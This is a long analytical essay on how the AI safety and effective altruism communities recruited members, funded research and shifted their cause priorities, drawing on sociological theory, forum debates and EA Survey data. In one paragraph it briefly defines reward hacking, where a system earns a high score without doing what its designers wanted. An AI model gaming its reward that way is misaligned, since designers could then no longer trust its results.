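The term "epistemic culture" comes from the sociologist Karin Knorr Cetina, who in a 1999 book compared how particle physicists and molecular biologists decide that they know something. The physicists worked in very large collaborations around a single detector and spent much of their effort studying its errors. The biologists worked at their own benches in small laboratories, and when a procedure failed they tended to vary it until something worked. Both groups produced sound science. Describing AI safety's epistemic culture can explain how its members come to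 accept claims, but whether those claims are sound has to be judged separately.

### From a student club to a laboratory

Ahmed and colleagues open with an imaginary computer science student at an American university who is interested in the ethics of the technology she is learning to build. She joins a student group, reads *Superintelligence* and finds forums where people debate how AI will shape humanity's future. Their discussions of how to do the most good persuade her to make a career of reducing AI risk. She takes a job at a company that builds large language models, and in her spare time she reads papers on the forums about making such models safer. Eventually she realises that the community that influenced her main decisions is also influencing how companies, universities, journalists and policymakers think about AI.

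Nobody in this story deceives the student, and each step makes sense given the one before. But she never has to spend time with a well-informed person who disagrees. Her job is also to build the models. People who worry about AI risk have often gone to work for the companies whose products worry them, and the typical career described in the paper ends at such a company too.

A student enters the field through forums and career advice. 80,000 Hours explains why AI is a pressing problem and also lists vacancies. Ahmed told Overthink that its job board included posts at OpenAI and Anthropic, and eventually at Microsoft and the British government. If the student writes a good forum post, the next student will read it, and she may be noticed by someone who is hiring. Forum posts are not peer reviewed, and Ahmed observed that a feeling of urgency leads people to build on one another's work very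 quickly. The speed suits a fast-moving subject, but ten later posts can rely on a mistake before any outsider has seen it. However, forum readers reward some dissent, as they did with Holden Karnofsky's criticism of the Singularity Institute.

Members discuss recruiting openly. The EA Forum's *Building the field of AI safety* defines field-building as growing, shaping or otherwise improving AI safety "as an intellectual community". A LessWrong post, *Now What*, mocks some of the reasoning behind recruiting as a "classic EA pyramid scheme argument". By that reasoning, recruiting two people like oneself multiplies one's impact, but if everyone only recruited, nobody would do the research.

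If a student believes forecasts that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to match people at most intellectual tasks, will probably arrive within ten years, she has reason to change her plans before she graduates. She can also make forecasts herself. In March 2024, Harvard's AI Safety Student Team published *AI Benchmarks* (2024), a set of questions on the forecasting site Metaculus about how AI models would perform on standard technical tests. The club was both training its members and adding to the community's predictions.

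Of the four sites, forecasting has the best protection against error, because forecasts are eventually checked against what happens. The Harvard series closed within ten months. The protection weakens as questions look further ahead. Metaculus' *Five Years After AGI* (2024) has 33 questions and runs until 2036, and nobody would be alive to score a correct forecast of human extinction.

Research papers turn the worry about superintelligence into tasks that researchers can work on. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, trace how a 2016 paper, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, turned the philosophers' concerns into a technical agenda. One of its five problems was reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score without doing what its designers wanted. A student can test whether a model does this in a game, even though she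 cannot test whether superintelligence would end humanity. Writing up the result gives her co-authors and a credential, and later students can extend the experiment.

Newcomers also learn from the field's papers what counts as evidence. Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, used a language model to classify 69,290 conference papers and found that 94% of those on safety relied on automated metrics. One expert interviewed for *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) said that AI safety did not yet accept research on human subjects as a necessary part of evaluation. A field with these habits is well placed to find dangers that appear in tests of a model, but it will probably be slower to notice those that appear only when people use it.

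Prize competitions pay for work on questions that the community has chosen. The Center for AI Safety's *USD250k in Prizes* announced SafeBench, a contest for new tests of AI safety that opened in March 2024 with money from Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation. It offered three prizes of $50,000 and five of $20,000, and excluded any test released before the contest began. In an advertisement for jobs at the center, Oliver Z listed safety competitions among the projects it runs "to accelerate the growth of the safety community".

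Funders can also use prizes to encourage disagreement. In September 2022 the FTX Future Fund offered up to $1.5 million for arguments that would greatly change its estimates of the danger from AI, in either direction. The offer suggests that the community wanted to do more than reinforce its beliefs, although the fund's staff and the judges they chose would have decided which arguments should win.

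Money and prizes can increase the amount of work on AI safety without changing anyone's opinion of AI risk. An engineer could enter and win SafeBench, for example, because they like designing tests and want the $50,000 prize, without believing that AI threatens humanity. The field's growth is therefore weak evidence that this belief has spread.

### What every new field needs

The sociologists Scott Frickel and Neil Gross proposed a general theory of scientific and intellectual movements in 2005. They defined a movement as a collective effort to pursue a programme of research or thought against resistance from other scholars. They argued that a movement is more likely to emerge when respected insiders are unhappy with their field's direction. In their account, its success then depends on resources such as jobs, money and prestige, on settings where members can meet and recruit others, and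 on presenting its ideas in terms that matter to the people its members hope to win over. They did not include the truth of a movement's ideas among these conditions, and they meant the theory to cover movements that turned out to be right as well as those that turned out to be wrong.

AI safety meets these conditions, and so does AI ethics, whose members include many of its critics.

| Condition | AI safety | AI ethics |
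|---|---|---|
| Unhappy insiders | Stuart Russell, later Geoffrey Hinton | Computer scientists who found racial and gender bias in working systems |
| Resources | Technology donors, then companies and governments | University posts, institutes such as AI Now |
| Places to recruit | Campus clubs, forums, fellowships | Reading groups, specialist conferences |
| Persuasive framing | Loss of control restated as problems in machine learning | Injustice restated as errors that researchers can count |

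The fit is poorest at the beginning, when the movement had no respected insiders. From Frickel and Gross's account, we would expect a movement without them to be obscure, as this one was. Russell's support, Elon Musk's money and Nick Bostrom's book then arrived at nearly the same time, so we cannot tell from this case which mattered most.

The last row of the table may explain why the alliance became so broad. *Contesting AI Safety* (Wang, 2024), drawing on Ahmed and colleagues, calls "safety" a boundary object, meaning an idea that lets groups cooperate without agreeing on exactly what it means. If Wang is right, part of the apparent consensus is only agreement to use the same word. For example, a 2022 White House document used "safety" to cover protection from discrimination as well as malfunction, while a Californian bill used it mainly for preventing mass casualties.

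### Does the process discredit the belief?

Recruitment, grants and prizes are ordinary ways of building a field. *Abstracted Away* (2026) was written by people who felt alienated from mainstream AI research. They looked for scholars who shared their concerns and found some around Stanford's Graduate School of Education. One of them hosted a reading group there on a paper about the eugenic ideas behind modern AI. They wrote that such a community would help them become the scholars they wanted to be. The imaginary student's experience is similar, apart from the reading list. Investment firms also recruit through contests. The same Metaculus page advertised a tournament run with the investment firm Bridgewater that offered $25,000 in prizes and a chance of opportunities at the firm.

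Ahmed concedes much of this. People often ask her whether the AI safety community distorts the institutions it works through, and she told Overthink that it uses them as they were designed to be used. She is still a critic who has worked at the AI Now Institute, and in the same conversation she called fears of extinction speculative and the release of ChatGPT a marketing stunt. Her views do not make the description of the four sites wrong, and she found most of the people she interviewed very earnest.

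People who found a field out of alarm can also turn out to be right. Frickel studied genetic toxicology before he wrote the general theory. Geneticists built that field from the late 1960s because they feared that everyday chemicals were causing mutations. They founded a society, ran training courses, lobbied officials and developed tests. In 1970, a sociologist could have described them as a small group of activists spreading their own worries through institutions they had created. But some common chemicals do cause mutations, and screening for them became routine.

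How the consensus formed does affect how much an outsider should learn from it. If a student club would make its members worry whether or not AI was dangerous, the number of worried members is not evidence about the danger either way. So the important question is how easily the community could discover that it was wrong.

The evidence on this is limited and mixed. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, checked ten alignment papers and found none that cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim. Nine of the ten discussed their own limitations seriously. One person coded the papers, and a sample this small is consistent with a true rate of independent checking as high as 28%. Navaie also considers independent verification limited in mainstream AI research, so the weakness may come more from computer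 science than from worry about extinction.

The community's separation from universities is another concern. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* argues that by building its own intellectual ecosystem, the field avoided academia's problems but perhaps lost some of academia's strengths. Those strengths include review by people with no obligations to the author. The criticism fits the field's early years better than the present, when most safety papers at the main conferences come from outside the old networks.

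### How much did each mechanism contribute?

Ahmed and colleagues describe how recruiting and research support each other, but they do not measure how many people each of the four sites persuaded, or how many would have come to worry about AI anyway. Ahmed went further on Overthink, saying that the movement would not have caught the public's attention without hundreds of millions of dollars in philanthropy. That is plausible, but it is a claim about publicity, and members' conviction may have had other causes.

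Two of her own observations count against a purely social explanation. She recalled that many sceptics on the fringes of these communities suddenly became very concerned when ChatGPT appeared. They already had the contacts, but they had not seen a machine do what ChatGPT did. She also said that the people most certain of disaster, who want to halt AI development, are not particularly well funded, which would be surprising if money produced belief. Karnofsky's change of mind is also difficult to explain on this view, because it came before his foundation's heavy spending on AI risk.

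A better case for the power of money comes from work on the welfare of AI systems. *guneyulasturker's Quick takes*, a forum post from October 2025, noted that more people had begun this work after grants from Longview, a philanthropic adviser, and compared the change with an earlier stage of AI safety. If the same methods can quickly staff a quite different cause, the staffing of AI safety can be explained without appealing to the quality of its arguments. But the post discusses only how many people do the work, not whether the grants changed anyone's mind or gave jobs to people who already cared.

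More recent writers have extended the account, sometimes on weak evidence. Silva adopts the description of an epistemic community and adds a claim by Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres that its ideas descend from eugenics. Observations about forums and prizes don't support that claim, which would need its own historical evidence. Ahmed has since turned to the press. In UCLA DataX's *7 Questions With Shazeda Ahmed*, she points out that philanthropic money places journalism fellows in major newsrooms, and that in recent years about a fifth of *Time* magazine's list of influential people in AI came from AI safety. She and a colleague regard this as a distortion of expert opinion. To establish that, they would need to know what share of an undistorted list would come from AI safety, and even then, influential people may not be representative of experts.

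### What the view predicts

If recruiting, money and shared methods produced most of the consensus, beliefs should change with funding and social contact. Concern should rise at a university after a club opens there, and in an organisation after it receives a grant for AI safety. People who leave the network's jobs and friendships should gradually become less worried, even if they keep reading about AI. Agreement should be strongest among people with the closest ties, and it should extend to questions the evidence doesn't settle, such as the decade in which AGI is likely to arrive or how a catastrophe would begin.

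People and money do link these organisations. The database AI Watch connects one researcher, Paul Christiano, with ten organisations, including MIRI, OpenAI and Open Philanthropy, though it counts positions over his whole career. *Ozzie Gooen's Shortform* gives an insider's impression that Open Philanthropy funds the large majority of most effective altruist activity, which would give many employees a reason not to quarrel with its priorities.

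Roytburg and Miller studied co-authorship on 6,442 papers on AI safety and AI ethics from 2020 to 2025, and reported that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one field. This probably overstates the division, because the calculation seems to leave out researchers who had published on both subjects, who made up 51% of the network. The percentages for the two fields and for the whole network agree exactly if those researchers are excluded. Ethics researchers also worked mostly with one another, so the clustering isn't unique to AI safety. Co-authorship data also don't measure what researchers believe.

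Even a close match between people's social ties and their beliefs would be hard to interpret, because worried people seek each other out. A student who joins an AI safety club may have been worried before she arrived. Following the same people over time would help, but clubs and fellowships provide arguments and friends at the same time, so either could explain why a member becomes more worried. A better test would randomly assign people to study the same readings alone or in a group. If the arguments persuade people, both sets of readers should end up about equally worried. If social ties are the cause, those who study alone should change less, and the difference should be larger for people whose group leads to a job.

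## The view that poverty relief was the public face and AI risk the inner priority

Some members and outside critics say that effective altruism used global poverty to attract recruits and then led the committed ones towards AI risk. If so, the rise of AI risk as a priority is partly an illusion, because the leaders had favoured it for years and later said so more openly.

People who make this claim can mean three different things. The mildest is that leaders came to care about new causes while the websites, talks and books, without anyone planning it, went on describing the old one. A stronger claim is that leaders chose to introduce newcomers to poverty first, because it was easier to accept, and to AI later. The most serious is that leaders deliberately misled newcomers about the movement's aims because they would not otherwise have joined or given. A staged introduction is also deceptive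 if a newcomer who asked what the leaders cared about most would not have got a straight answer.

### Michael Plant and the marketing gap

The philosopher Michael Plant (2017), in *The marketing gap and a plea for moral inclusivity*, complained that effective altruists advertised poverty relief while many of them thought the far future, and AI safety in particular, mattered more. He offered two possible explanations and did not choose between them. Poverty had been the original cause, so the publicity might not have caught up with the change in views, or effective altruists might believe that poverty was easier to sell than AI or animal suffering. He accused nobody of lying, but he thought that even a mistaken impression of dishonesty would do damage. A recruit who discovered what the outreach officer believed would stop trusting the officer, and perhaps others too.

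Plant wanted outreach organisations to say which problems matter most under several moral outlooks, without endorsing one. He argued that otherwise people who disagree leave, usually silently, and people who want jobs drift towards the opinions employers reward. Those who remain then become too confident because everyone around them agrees.

Some readers doubted that there was much of a gap. Global poverty had been the most popular single cause in the movement's surveys of 2014, 2015 and 2017, so the publicity matched the respondents' priorities even if it did not match the leaders'. Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours agreed that presenting effective altruism as poverty relief while supporting other causes was a big problem. He said 80,000 Hours had stopped doing it in 2014, implying that it had done so before. He also said that both the materials and the audience take years to catch up. Plant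 added a correction to his post two days after publishing it. Another reader, after years of outreach, had found that people accepted the general idea of helping others as much as possible more easily than expected. If that is typical, the movement did not need to introduce people to its ideas through poverty first.

### Mollie Gleiberman's archive

Gleiberman, then a doctoral student at the University of Antwerp's Institute of Development Policy, goes much further than Plant. In *Effective Altruism and the strategic ambiguity of 'doing good'* (2023), she argues that the movement's founders and core leaders put AI risk first from the beginning and regarded poverty relief as a first step in converting recruits.

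She observed effective altruists online for four years without taking part and collected more than 12,000 documents, of which she used 4,836 for this paper. About a quarter come from the EA Forum, LessWrong and Felicifia, a forum for utilitarians, who judge actions by how much they add to total well-being. Several of effective altruism's founders posted on Felicifia before the movement had a name. The other documents include blogs, grant records, course outlines, recordings and deleted web pages that she recovered from archives. She did no interviews because the Centre for Effective Altruism coaches members on talking to journalists and researchers, and she expected interviews to be less candid than the forums.

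The ambiguity her title refers to comes from phrases that listeners interpret for themselves. To a newcomer, "impartiality" means that a child in a distant country counts as much as a child next door. Among core members, according to Gleiberman, it mainly means that someone born millions of years from now counts as much as someone alive today. "Cause neutrality" at first means giving to a malaria charity rather than the local animal shelter, and later means giving to AI safety rather than the malaria charity. Because the words stay the same, each step seems to follow from one the recruit has already accepted.

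This is a good description of how people move from one cause to the other, but it cannot show what anyone intended, because an honest philosopher and a manipulative recruiter would use much the same words. Peter Singer's argument about the drowning child also extends a principle the reader accepts to a case the reader had not considered.

Her better evidence consists of statements about strategy. In 2011 a leader of Giving What We Can, posting on Felicifia as "utilitymonster", wrote that the organisation that became 80,000 Hours should talk publicly about lives saved and "let hardcore members hear about x-risk" (existential risk). Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in 2013 that the other parts of effective altruism mattered only as a way to get more people involved in "the actual plot". Two years later he argued that sending money to Africa had to be the public face. Scott Alexander, who supported AI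 risk charities, also thought their supporters should be fairly quiet about the subject in public.

These quotations show that influential people favoured a staged introduction, but not that the movement's organisations had adopted one as policy. Yudkowsky ran neither Giving What We Can nor the Centre for Effective Altruism. Alexander published his advice to keep quiet where anyone could read it. The Felicifia writer proposed moving resources to existential risk only if an excellent opportunity arose, which suggests that it was not already the settled priority. The same writer guessed that 10 to 15% of Giving What We Can's ordinary members were interested in existential risk.

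Nick Beckstead's case is more awkward for the movement because his public and academic statements come from the same years. He co-founded Giving What We Can's first American chapter in 2010 and, Gleiberman reports, presented himself in the media as focused on ending global poverty. Meanwhile, he was writing a doctoral thesis on the overwhelming importance of the far future, an extract of which won a Future of Humanity Institute contest in 2011. The pledge he was promoting covered only poverty relief at the time, so he described it accurately. But someone who joined because of those interviews would not have known what he thought mattered most.

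Gleiberman sometimes reads more into a quotation than it supports. She cites William MacAskill's remark that defining effective altruism is "a tricky balancing act" to illustrate the tension between broad appeal and attracting people sympathetic to the core's aims. In *The Definition of Effective Altruism*, MacAskill wants a definition that fits what effective altruists do and how their leaders understand effective altruism, and that is also useful to the public. To be useful, it must be broad enough for people with different moral views to accept and definite enough to help them do more good. Anyone defining a movement would face this problem, whether or not they had something to hide.

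In this paper Gleiberman argues that effective altruism was introduced in stages. She calls its two versions the result of "a deliberate strategy", but she doesn't doubt that everyone involved sincerely believes they are doing good. She comes closer to alleging deception with other phrases, such as "plausible deniability". In a companion paper, *Effective Altruism* (2023), subtitled "Doing transhumanism better", she calls the movement a "Trojan horse for transhumanism".

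The companion paper relies on older documents. In 2002 the transhumanist James Hughes advised his allies to win support by stressing safety and fairness. In the same year the Singularity Institute asked donors whether a small gift could do more good anywhere else. The appeal shows that people were raising money for AI by arguing from good done per dollar five years before GiveWell existed. But the two movements could share ideas and people without anyone planning it. Hughes was writing nine years before effective altruism got its name. The institute, now MIRI, also campaigns to halt progress towards the superintelligence that the Trojan horse was supposed to deliver.

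### The 2018 handbook

The Centre for Effective Altruism's handbook allows a more direct check because it was written for newcomers to the movement. In *Announcing the Effective Altruism Handbook, 2nd edition*, Max Dalton (2018) presented it on the Centre's behalf as an introduction to the movement's core concepts. Readers soon complained that it favoured one cause. One calculated that AI filled 45.7% of the pages on causes. The articles on poverty and animals each spent more than half their length on why a reader might not choose that cause. Yet only 16% of respondents to the movement's survey had named AI as their top cause. Among respondents who worked full-time for nonprofits, 11% chose AI and 44% chose poverty.

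Gregory Lewis, a long-standing member, replied by counting a different population, the staff of organisations that had recently posted updates in the movement's newsletter. About 66% worked at organisations focused on the far future, 22% on poverty and 12% on animals. Critics answered that his list left out animal groups such as the Good Food Institute, and that a large development charity would have no reason to send updates to the newsletter. Each side's account of what effective altruists believed depended on whom it counted as one, a circularity Plant had noticed a year earlier.

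Dalton apologised for not consulting more widely. He said the Centre had chosen the contents because its best guess favoured work to improve the long-term future, and that AI had three articles because readers were more likely to misunderstand it. The articles on poverty and animals had the same structure as the one on the long-term future, and that article also gave reasons for choosing another cause. He promised to label the handbook as the Centre's own work, and the Centre revised the contents within three weeks. That September the EA Newsletter (2018), which went to 49,118 subscribers, linked to what the Centre had written about how well it represented the community, partly in response to another critic, Joey Savoie. The Centre later postponed a planned third edition after a change of leadership.

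The dispute is hard to reconcile with concealment, at least by 2018, because readers were objecting that an introductory text contained too much about AI. It does confirm that the Centre's priorities differed from those of most survey respondents. Dalton also told a reader that MacAskill's *Doing Good Better*, which concentrates on poverty, was probably the better first introduction, although he preferred the handbook's choice of causes. This still meant introducing people to the causes in stages, but Dalton explained it publicly.

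Gleiberman would answer that leaders became open about AI only around 2016 or 2017, and that this openness was a change in communication strategy. She may be right, but if she treats both silence and openness as signs of strategy, nothing the leaders published could count against her explanation.

### What the movement's defenders can say

Much of Gleiberman's own archive supports the reply that leaders wrote openly about AI risk from early on. She used no private documents, and she describes the agenda as "hidden in plain sight". MacAskill discussed existential risk on Felicifia and LessWrong between 2010 and 2012. The first edition of *The Effective Altruism Handbook*, which Ryan Carey edited in 2015, had a chapter called "Preventing Human Extinction" in the same section as "Your Dollar Goes Further Overseas". Singer's *The Most Good You Can Do*, a popular book from the same year, explains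 MIRI's case in its last chapter, although he treats it as something for the more philosophical effective altruists to discuss. But public information can still fail to reach the people it concerns, since someone who had watched Singer's talk on charity had no reason to search a utilitarian forum for his allies' other opinions.

Introductions also have to simplify, and mosquito nets illustrate cost-effectiveness better than superintelligence does. How much the omission matters depends on what the newcomer is deciding. A donor who heard a talk and gave to the Against Malaria Foundation still paid for nets, whatever the speaker thought about AI, but a student who planned a career around the movement had more reason to feel misled. A 2019 guide for local groups, which Gleiberman quotes, advised members that poverty and animal welfare were easier places to start. It also told them to mention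 less familiar causes, so that nobody would suspect a "bait and switch". The guide is evidence that newcomers were introduced to the causes in stages, but also that groups were advised to avoid deceiving them.

By then, introductions for academic readers also mentioned other causes. In the first paragraph of their encyclopedia entry *Effective Altruism*, Pummer and MacAskill (2019) list AI among the world's severe problems. In an overview with the same title, MacAskill cites GiveWell's estimate that saving a life costs about $3,500 to show how much good a donor can do, and adds in the same paragraph that donors might do far more good through other causes.

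A third defence is that some leaders really did change their minds. This fits Holden Karnofsky well. In 2012, when the core leaders already put AI risk first according to Gleiberman, Karnofsky published a long case against funding the Singularity Institute. He is unlikely to have done that to protect a plan to fund it.

MacAskill's case is harder to judge. In 2022 he recalled that the thought of helping unknown future people had initially left him cold, and he said he had tried to write the case for longtermism that would have convinced him a decade earlier. In 2012, however, he had written approvingly that new effective altruists tend to start with poverty or animals and are often persuaded by the arguments about existential risk. Gleiberman thinks the 2022 account rewrites history. Both statements could be true, because a person can respect a cause and be pleased when others take it up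 without ranking it first himself. But MacAskill knew in 2012 that recruits tended to move towards existential risk, and his articles for the news site Quartz between 2013 and 2015 helped to present him as a campaigner against poverty.

### Evidence that would separate the three versions

Gleiberman's quotations show leaders choosing what to emphasise, but do not show them denying their priorities to people who asked. Jonas Vollmer introduced people to the priorities of his fundraising group, Raising for Effective Giving, in stages. When someone asked him about the group in 2018, he said openly that it prioritised long-term causes but found it much easier to raise money for poverty charities. The table sets out what researchers could expect to find under each version if they collected more evidence.

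| Evidence | Unplanned gap | Staged introduction | Deception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private and public statements by the same person at the same time | They agree, or the public ones are out of date | The emphasis differs, but the person admits the difference if asked | The person hides or denies the private view |
| Introductory courses over time | AI appears some years after leaders adopt it | AI is on the syllabus early but comes late in the course | AI is missing until participants have committed themselves |
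| What newcomers knew when they joined | It depends on whom they met | Most had heard of AI as a cause, but few knew how highly leaders ranked it | Most did not know, and leaders relied on this |

Private statements would be the most useful evidence, but an archive of public posts contains few of them. A partial exception is a recording of a GiveWell board meeting in January 2013, in which Karnofsky said he had never believed that proven charities were the only way to do the most good. Gleiberman presents the remark as an attempt to revise the movement's history, but Karnofsky made it before he began advocating work on AI risk, so it can hardly have been an excuse for doing so.

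The three handbooks roughly show how introductory material changed. The 2015 handbook had a chapter on extinction, and the 2018 handbook gave AI almost half of its pages on causes. The Centre for Effective Altruism's *The Effective Altruism Handbook* (2021) covered existential risk, longtermism and AI after effectiveness and empathy. This sequence fits either an unplanned gap or a staged introduction. The talks and starter packs that student groups used between 2009 and 2014 would be a better test, because most of the accusations concern those years.

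Newcomers' accounts differ. One forum user joined because of GiveWell's charities, took several years to accept longtermism and never felt duped. Jan Kulveit, who joined in 2016, was happy to learn that the movement's core members cared most about the far future, but he compared its communication, with some exaggeration, to that of a conspiracy or a church. Sam Hilton, who organised local groups, heard people worry about a bait and switch. All three stayed long enough to write about it on a forum, so their accounts may be kinder than those of people who left. To include those who left, a researcher would need to ask new members which causes they think the leaders rank highest, then find the same people again after some have gone.

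## Did members change their minds, or did the membership change?

Effective altruists as a group have become more worried about AI risk, but every explanation of the cause's rise fits that trend. The explanations are easier to tell apart if we know whether members changed their minds or newcomers arrived already worried while sceptics left.

The main evidence is the EA Survey, a questionnaire for people who identify with effective altruism. It doesn't cover the many AI safety researchers who have no connection with the movement.

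### Who answers the EA Survey

The survey ran in 2014 and 2015, every year from 2017 to 2020, and again in 2022 and 2024. Volunteers at the nonprofit Rethink Charity led the early rounds, and the research organisation Rethink Priorities runs it now. In a funding appeal, *2024 version of the EA Survey*, the Rethink Priorities team said the EA Infrastructure Fund, a grantmaker inside the movement, was paying half the cost. The team wanted several other donors to avoid depending on any one. It also does commissioned work for Open Philanthropy, the Centre for Effective Altruism and 80,000 Hours, so it is not really an outside observer.

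Nobody has a list of effective altruists from which to draw a random sample, so the team posts an open link on the EA Forum and social media, and asks local groups, newsletters and friendly organisations to share it. In 2022, about 29% of roughly 3,570 respondents came from the EA Forum and 21% from 80,000 Hours. Another 12% followed a link shared by another respondent. Someone who gives a tenth of her salary to malaria charities but reads none of these sites may never hear of the survey.

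The survey method over-represents the most committed members. Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2019* report on the size of the movement compared responses with other records and estimated that about 40% of highly engaged effective altruists had taken part, and a smaller share of the rest. It estimated that the movement had around 2,315 highly engaged people and 6,500 active ones (90% confidence interval 4,700 to 10,000). Researchers can't correct the sample with much confidence when the size of the population is so uncertain. According to Rethink Priorities' *Demographics*, even year-to-year changes are uncertain for this reason.

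Respondents rate their own engagement on a five-point scale introduced in 2019. Mild engagement means having read a few articles or spent about five hours on the 80,000 Hours website. Considerable engagement might mean attending an EA Global conference or organising a meetup, and high engagement might mean leading a local group or working at an effective altruist organisation. Analysts usually combine the top two levels as "highly engaged". That group grew from 44% of respondents in 2019 to 55% in 2022 and, judging by the published averages, to about 57% in 2024.

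The questions have changed too. In 2014 respondents had only two answers to choose from for each cause. Since 2015 they have rated each cause on a five-point scale, from deserving no resources to being the top priority. Politics was on the list in 2015 and 2017 but not after that. Nuclear security, biosecurity (protection against pandemics and biological weapons) and mental health were added in 2018.

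Changes in how a survey asks its questions can affect the results more than changes of opinion do. In 2019, when respondents rated causes one by one, global poverty received the most "top priority" answers. When the same people had to choose one of five broad areas, 41% chose the long-term future and the reduction of catastrophic and existential risks, more than chose any other. In 2020, 68.5% of respondents agreed with an explicit statement of longtermism. In 2022, a new question described effects on the very long-term future as "the most important consideration" in doing good, and only 46% agreed. Because the wording changed, comparing the two figures directly would give the misleading impression that support for longtermism had collapsed.

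### Three sources of change in an average

Suppose the same question does appear in two surveys and the average answer rises. The change has three parts:

change in the average = (S1 − S0) + j(J − S1) − l(L − S0)

S0 and S1 are the average answers, before and after, of the people who stayed. J is the average among those who joined in between, and j is their share of the second group. L is the average among those who left, measured before they left, and l is their share of the first group. The last term has a minus sign because the average rises when people with low ratings leave.

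Here is an example with invented numbers. A movement of 1,000 people rates AI risk on the five-point scale. Of these, 400 leave, so l is 0.4, and their average rating was 2.7. The 600 who stay move from 3.2 to 3.4. Another 600 people join, making up half of the new total of 1,200, so j is 0.5, and they rate AI risk at 3.8. The formula gives

0.2 + 0.5 × (3.8 − 3.4) − 0.4 × (2.7 − 3.2) = 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.6

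The movement's average has risen from 3.0 to 3.6, but the average among people who stayed has risen by only 0.2. The other 0.4, two thirds of the rise, is the composition effect, which comes from people joining and leaving.

To use the formula, a researcher has to match individual respondents across surveys. Even then, anyone who answered once and did not answer again counts as a "leaver", including committed members who were too busy to respond. S1 − S0 measures how far the stayers' views moved, but not whether reading, friends or pay moved them.

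### The 184 people who answered in 2015 and 2017

Hurford and Barnett (2017) found 184 people who had taken both the 2015 and 2017 surveys, and matched their answers anonymously using scrambled email addresses. They then counted how many had moved each cause into or out of their "top" or "near top" ratings. 19.57% of the panel (36 people) had moved AI into that group, and 3.8% (7 people) had moved it out. The table also converts their other percentages into numbers of people.

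| Change between 2015 and 2017 | People who raised the cause | People who lowered it | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI as a top or near-top cause | 36 | 7 | +29 |
| AI as the top cause | 24 | 13 | +11 |
| Poverty as a top or near-top cause | 9 | 17 | −8 |
| Poverty as the top cause | 11 | 35 | −24 |

Some of these differences could be due to chance. If people who changed were equally likely to move either way, a split as uneven as 36 to 7 would occur about once in 100,000 tries, and one as uneven as the 17 to 9 against poverty about once in six. The 17 to 9 split is therefore weak evidence on its own, but the fall in top rankings for poverty, 35 against 11, is much harder to attribute to chance. On the whole, people in the panel still considered poverty important but became less likely to put it first, while a good number began to take AI seriously as a priority.

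Other far-future causes had a net gain of 14 people, and animal welfare also gained. Politics had the largest net loss, 13 people, even though the two years included the Brexit referendum and Donald Trump's election. So support did not simply shift from every other cause to AI, and being in the news did not always increase a cause's support.

This is the best direct evidence that individuals changed their minds, and it comes from five years before ChatGPT. But the panel is small and probably unusual. At least 1,900 people answered the 2015 survey, so the 184 are fewer than one in ten of them. They cared enough to fill in a long questionnaire twice, and they used the same email address both times. People who had left the movement, whether over its interest in AI or for other reasons, would be missing. The panel therefore measures S1 − S0 only for a devoted minority, and it doesn't measure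 the other terms in the formula.

### Newcomers and veterans

Hurford and Barnett also made a comparison that included far more people, between 2017 survey respondents who had learned about effective altruism by 2013 and those who had learned about it later. The veterans were much less likely than the newcomers to rate poverty as a top or near-top cause, although most still did. About half of the veterans rated AI that highly, as did a smaller share of the newcomers. Both differences were far too large to be chance, and they persisted when Hurford and Barnett moved the dividing year.

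The 2015 survey is evidence against the idea that this shows people joining out of concern for poverty and coming round to AI after a few years. That idea would fit the common belief, behind Michael Plant's complaint about marketing, that the movement attracts people with one cause and keeps them with another. But if time in the movement made people care less about poverty, veterans should have rated it lower than newcomers did in 2015 as well. Instead, newcomers rated it lower.

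The reversal suggests that people who joined in different years had different interests from the start. Hurford and Barnett acknowledged that the veterans of 2017 might always have cared less about poverty, and that the data were "not entirely clear". Surveys of veterans also include only those who stayed, so a group that began with many poverty supporters could appear to grow keener on AI only because those supporters left.

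For AI itself, the panel and the comparison of newcomers with veterans lead to the same conclusion. The panel deserves more weight because it follows the same 184 people, so recruitment cannot explain its change of 36 against 7.

### What members remembered in 2019

Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2019* asked people whether the cause they had most prioritised when they first became involved was different from their present one. Of the 1,944 who answered, 42% said it was, according to the survey's report on causes. Of the 784 who specified their former cause, 57% named global poverty and 11% named climate change, the second most common answer. When required to pick one broad area, a little over half of those who had changed chose the long-term future.

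These figures depend partly on how many people started in each area. If most people start out prioritizing global poverty, most people who change will have started there, even if its supporters are no more likely to change than anyone else. The answers of people who ended up in each area are more informative. Of the respondents who chose global poverty in 2019, 84% had never had a different cause. Of those who chose the long-term future, 55% had changed since joining, but nearly half said they had arrived with that priority.

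All of this relies on people's memories. Someone who has worked on AI safety for four years may forget how little it once interested her, which would make changes look rarer than they were. Or she may exaggerate how much her views changed because she enjoys telling the story of how arguments persuaded her. The 2015 to 2017 panel avoids this problem because its members recorded their views at the time. The 2019 question covers ten times as many people, but both it and the panel miss those who changed their minds and then left.

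People who had changed cause had been involved for 3.6 years on average, compared with 3.2 years for those who had not. Those involved longer were somewhat more likely to have changed, but the gap is small, which fits poorly with the idea that long exposure slowly converts people. Many people may choose a cause early and then stop reconsidering it.

### What respondents supported in 2024

Global health and poverty was clearly the top cause in 2015. Its average rating then fell while the rating for AI risk rose, and by 2022 poverty, AI risk and biosecurity were close together at the top. In a supplementary survey run from December 2023 to January 2024, about 600 people said how they thought the movement should divide its resources. On average they gave 29.7% to global health and development, 23.8% to farmed and wild animals combined, 23.2% to AI risk and 16.0% to other existential risks.

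About 1,850 people rated causes in the 2024 survey. AI risk and global health had the highest average ratings, both just below "near-top priority", and about 70% of respondents put each of them at or near the top. About 35% called AI risk a top priority, compared with 30% for global health. Respondents could give more than one cause that rating.

Biosecurity came next, with 62% of respondents placing it at or near the top and 15% calling it the top priority. Animal welfare divided respondents more, with 21% calling it the top priority but about 45% rating it lower than near the top. For climate change, 35% placed it at or near the top and 38% wanted it to get few resources or none. Mental health was placed at or near the top by 19%.

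The survey also asked respondents to divide the movement's resources among four broad areas. The table shows the averages from Ballan's summary for Rethink Priorities, *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?*, and the survey's figures for less engaged respondents.

| Area | All respondents | Highly engaged | Less engaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longtermist causes, including global catastrophic risks | 35.0% | 38.9% | 29.7% |
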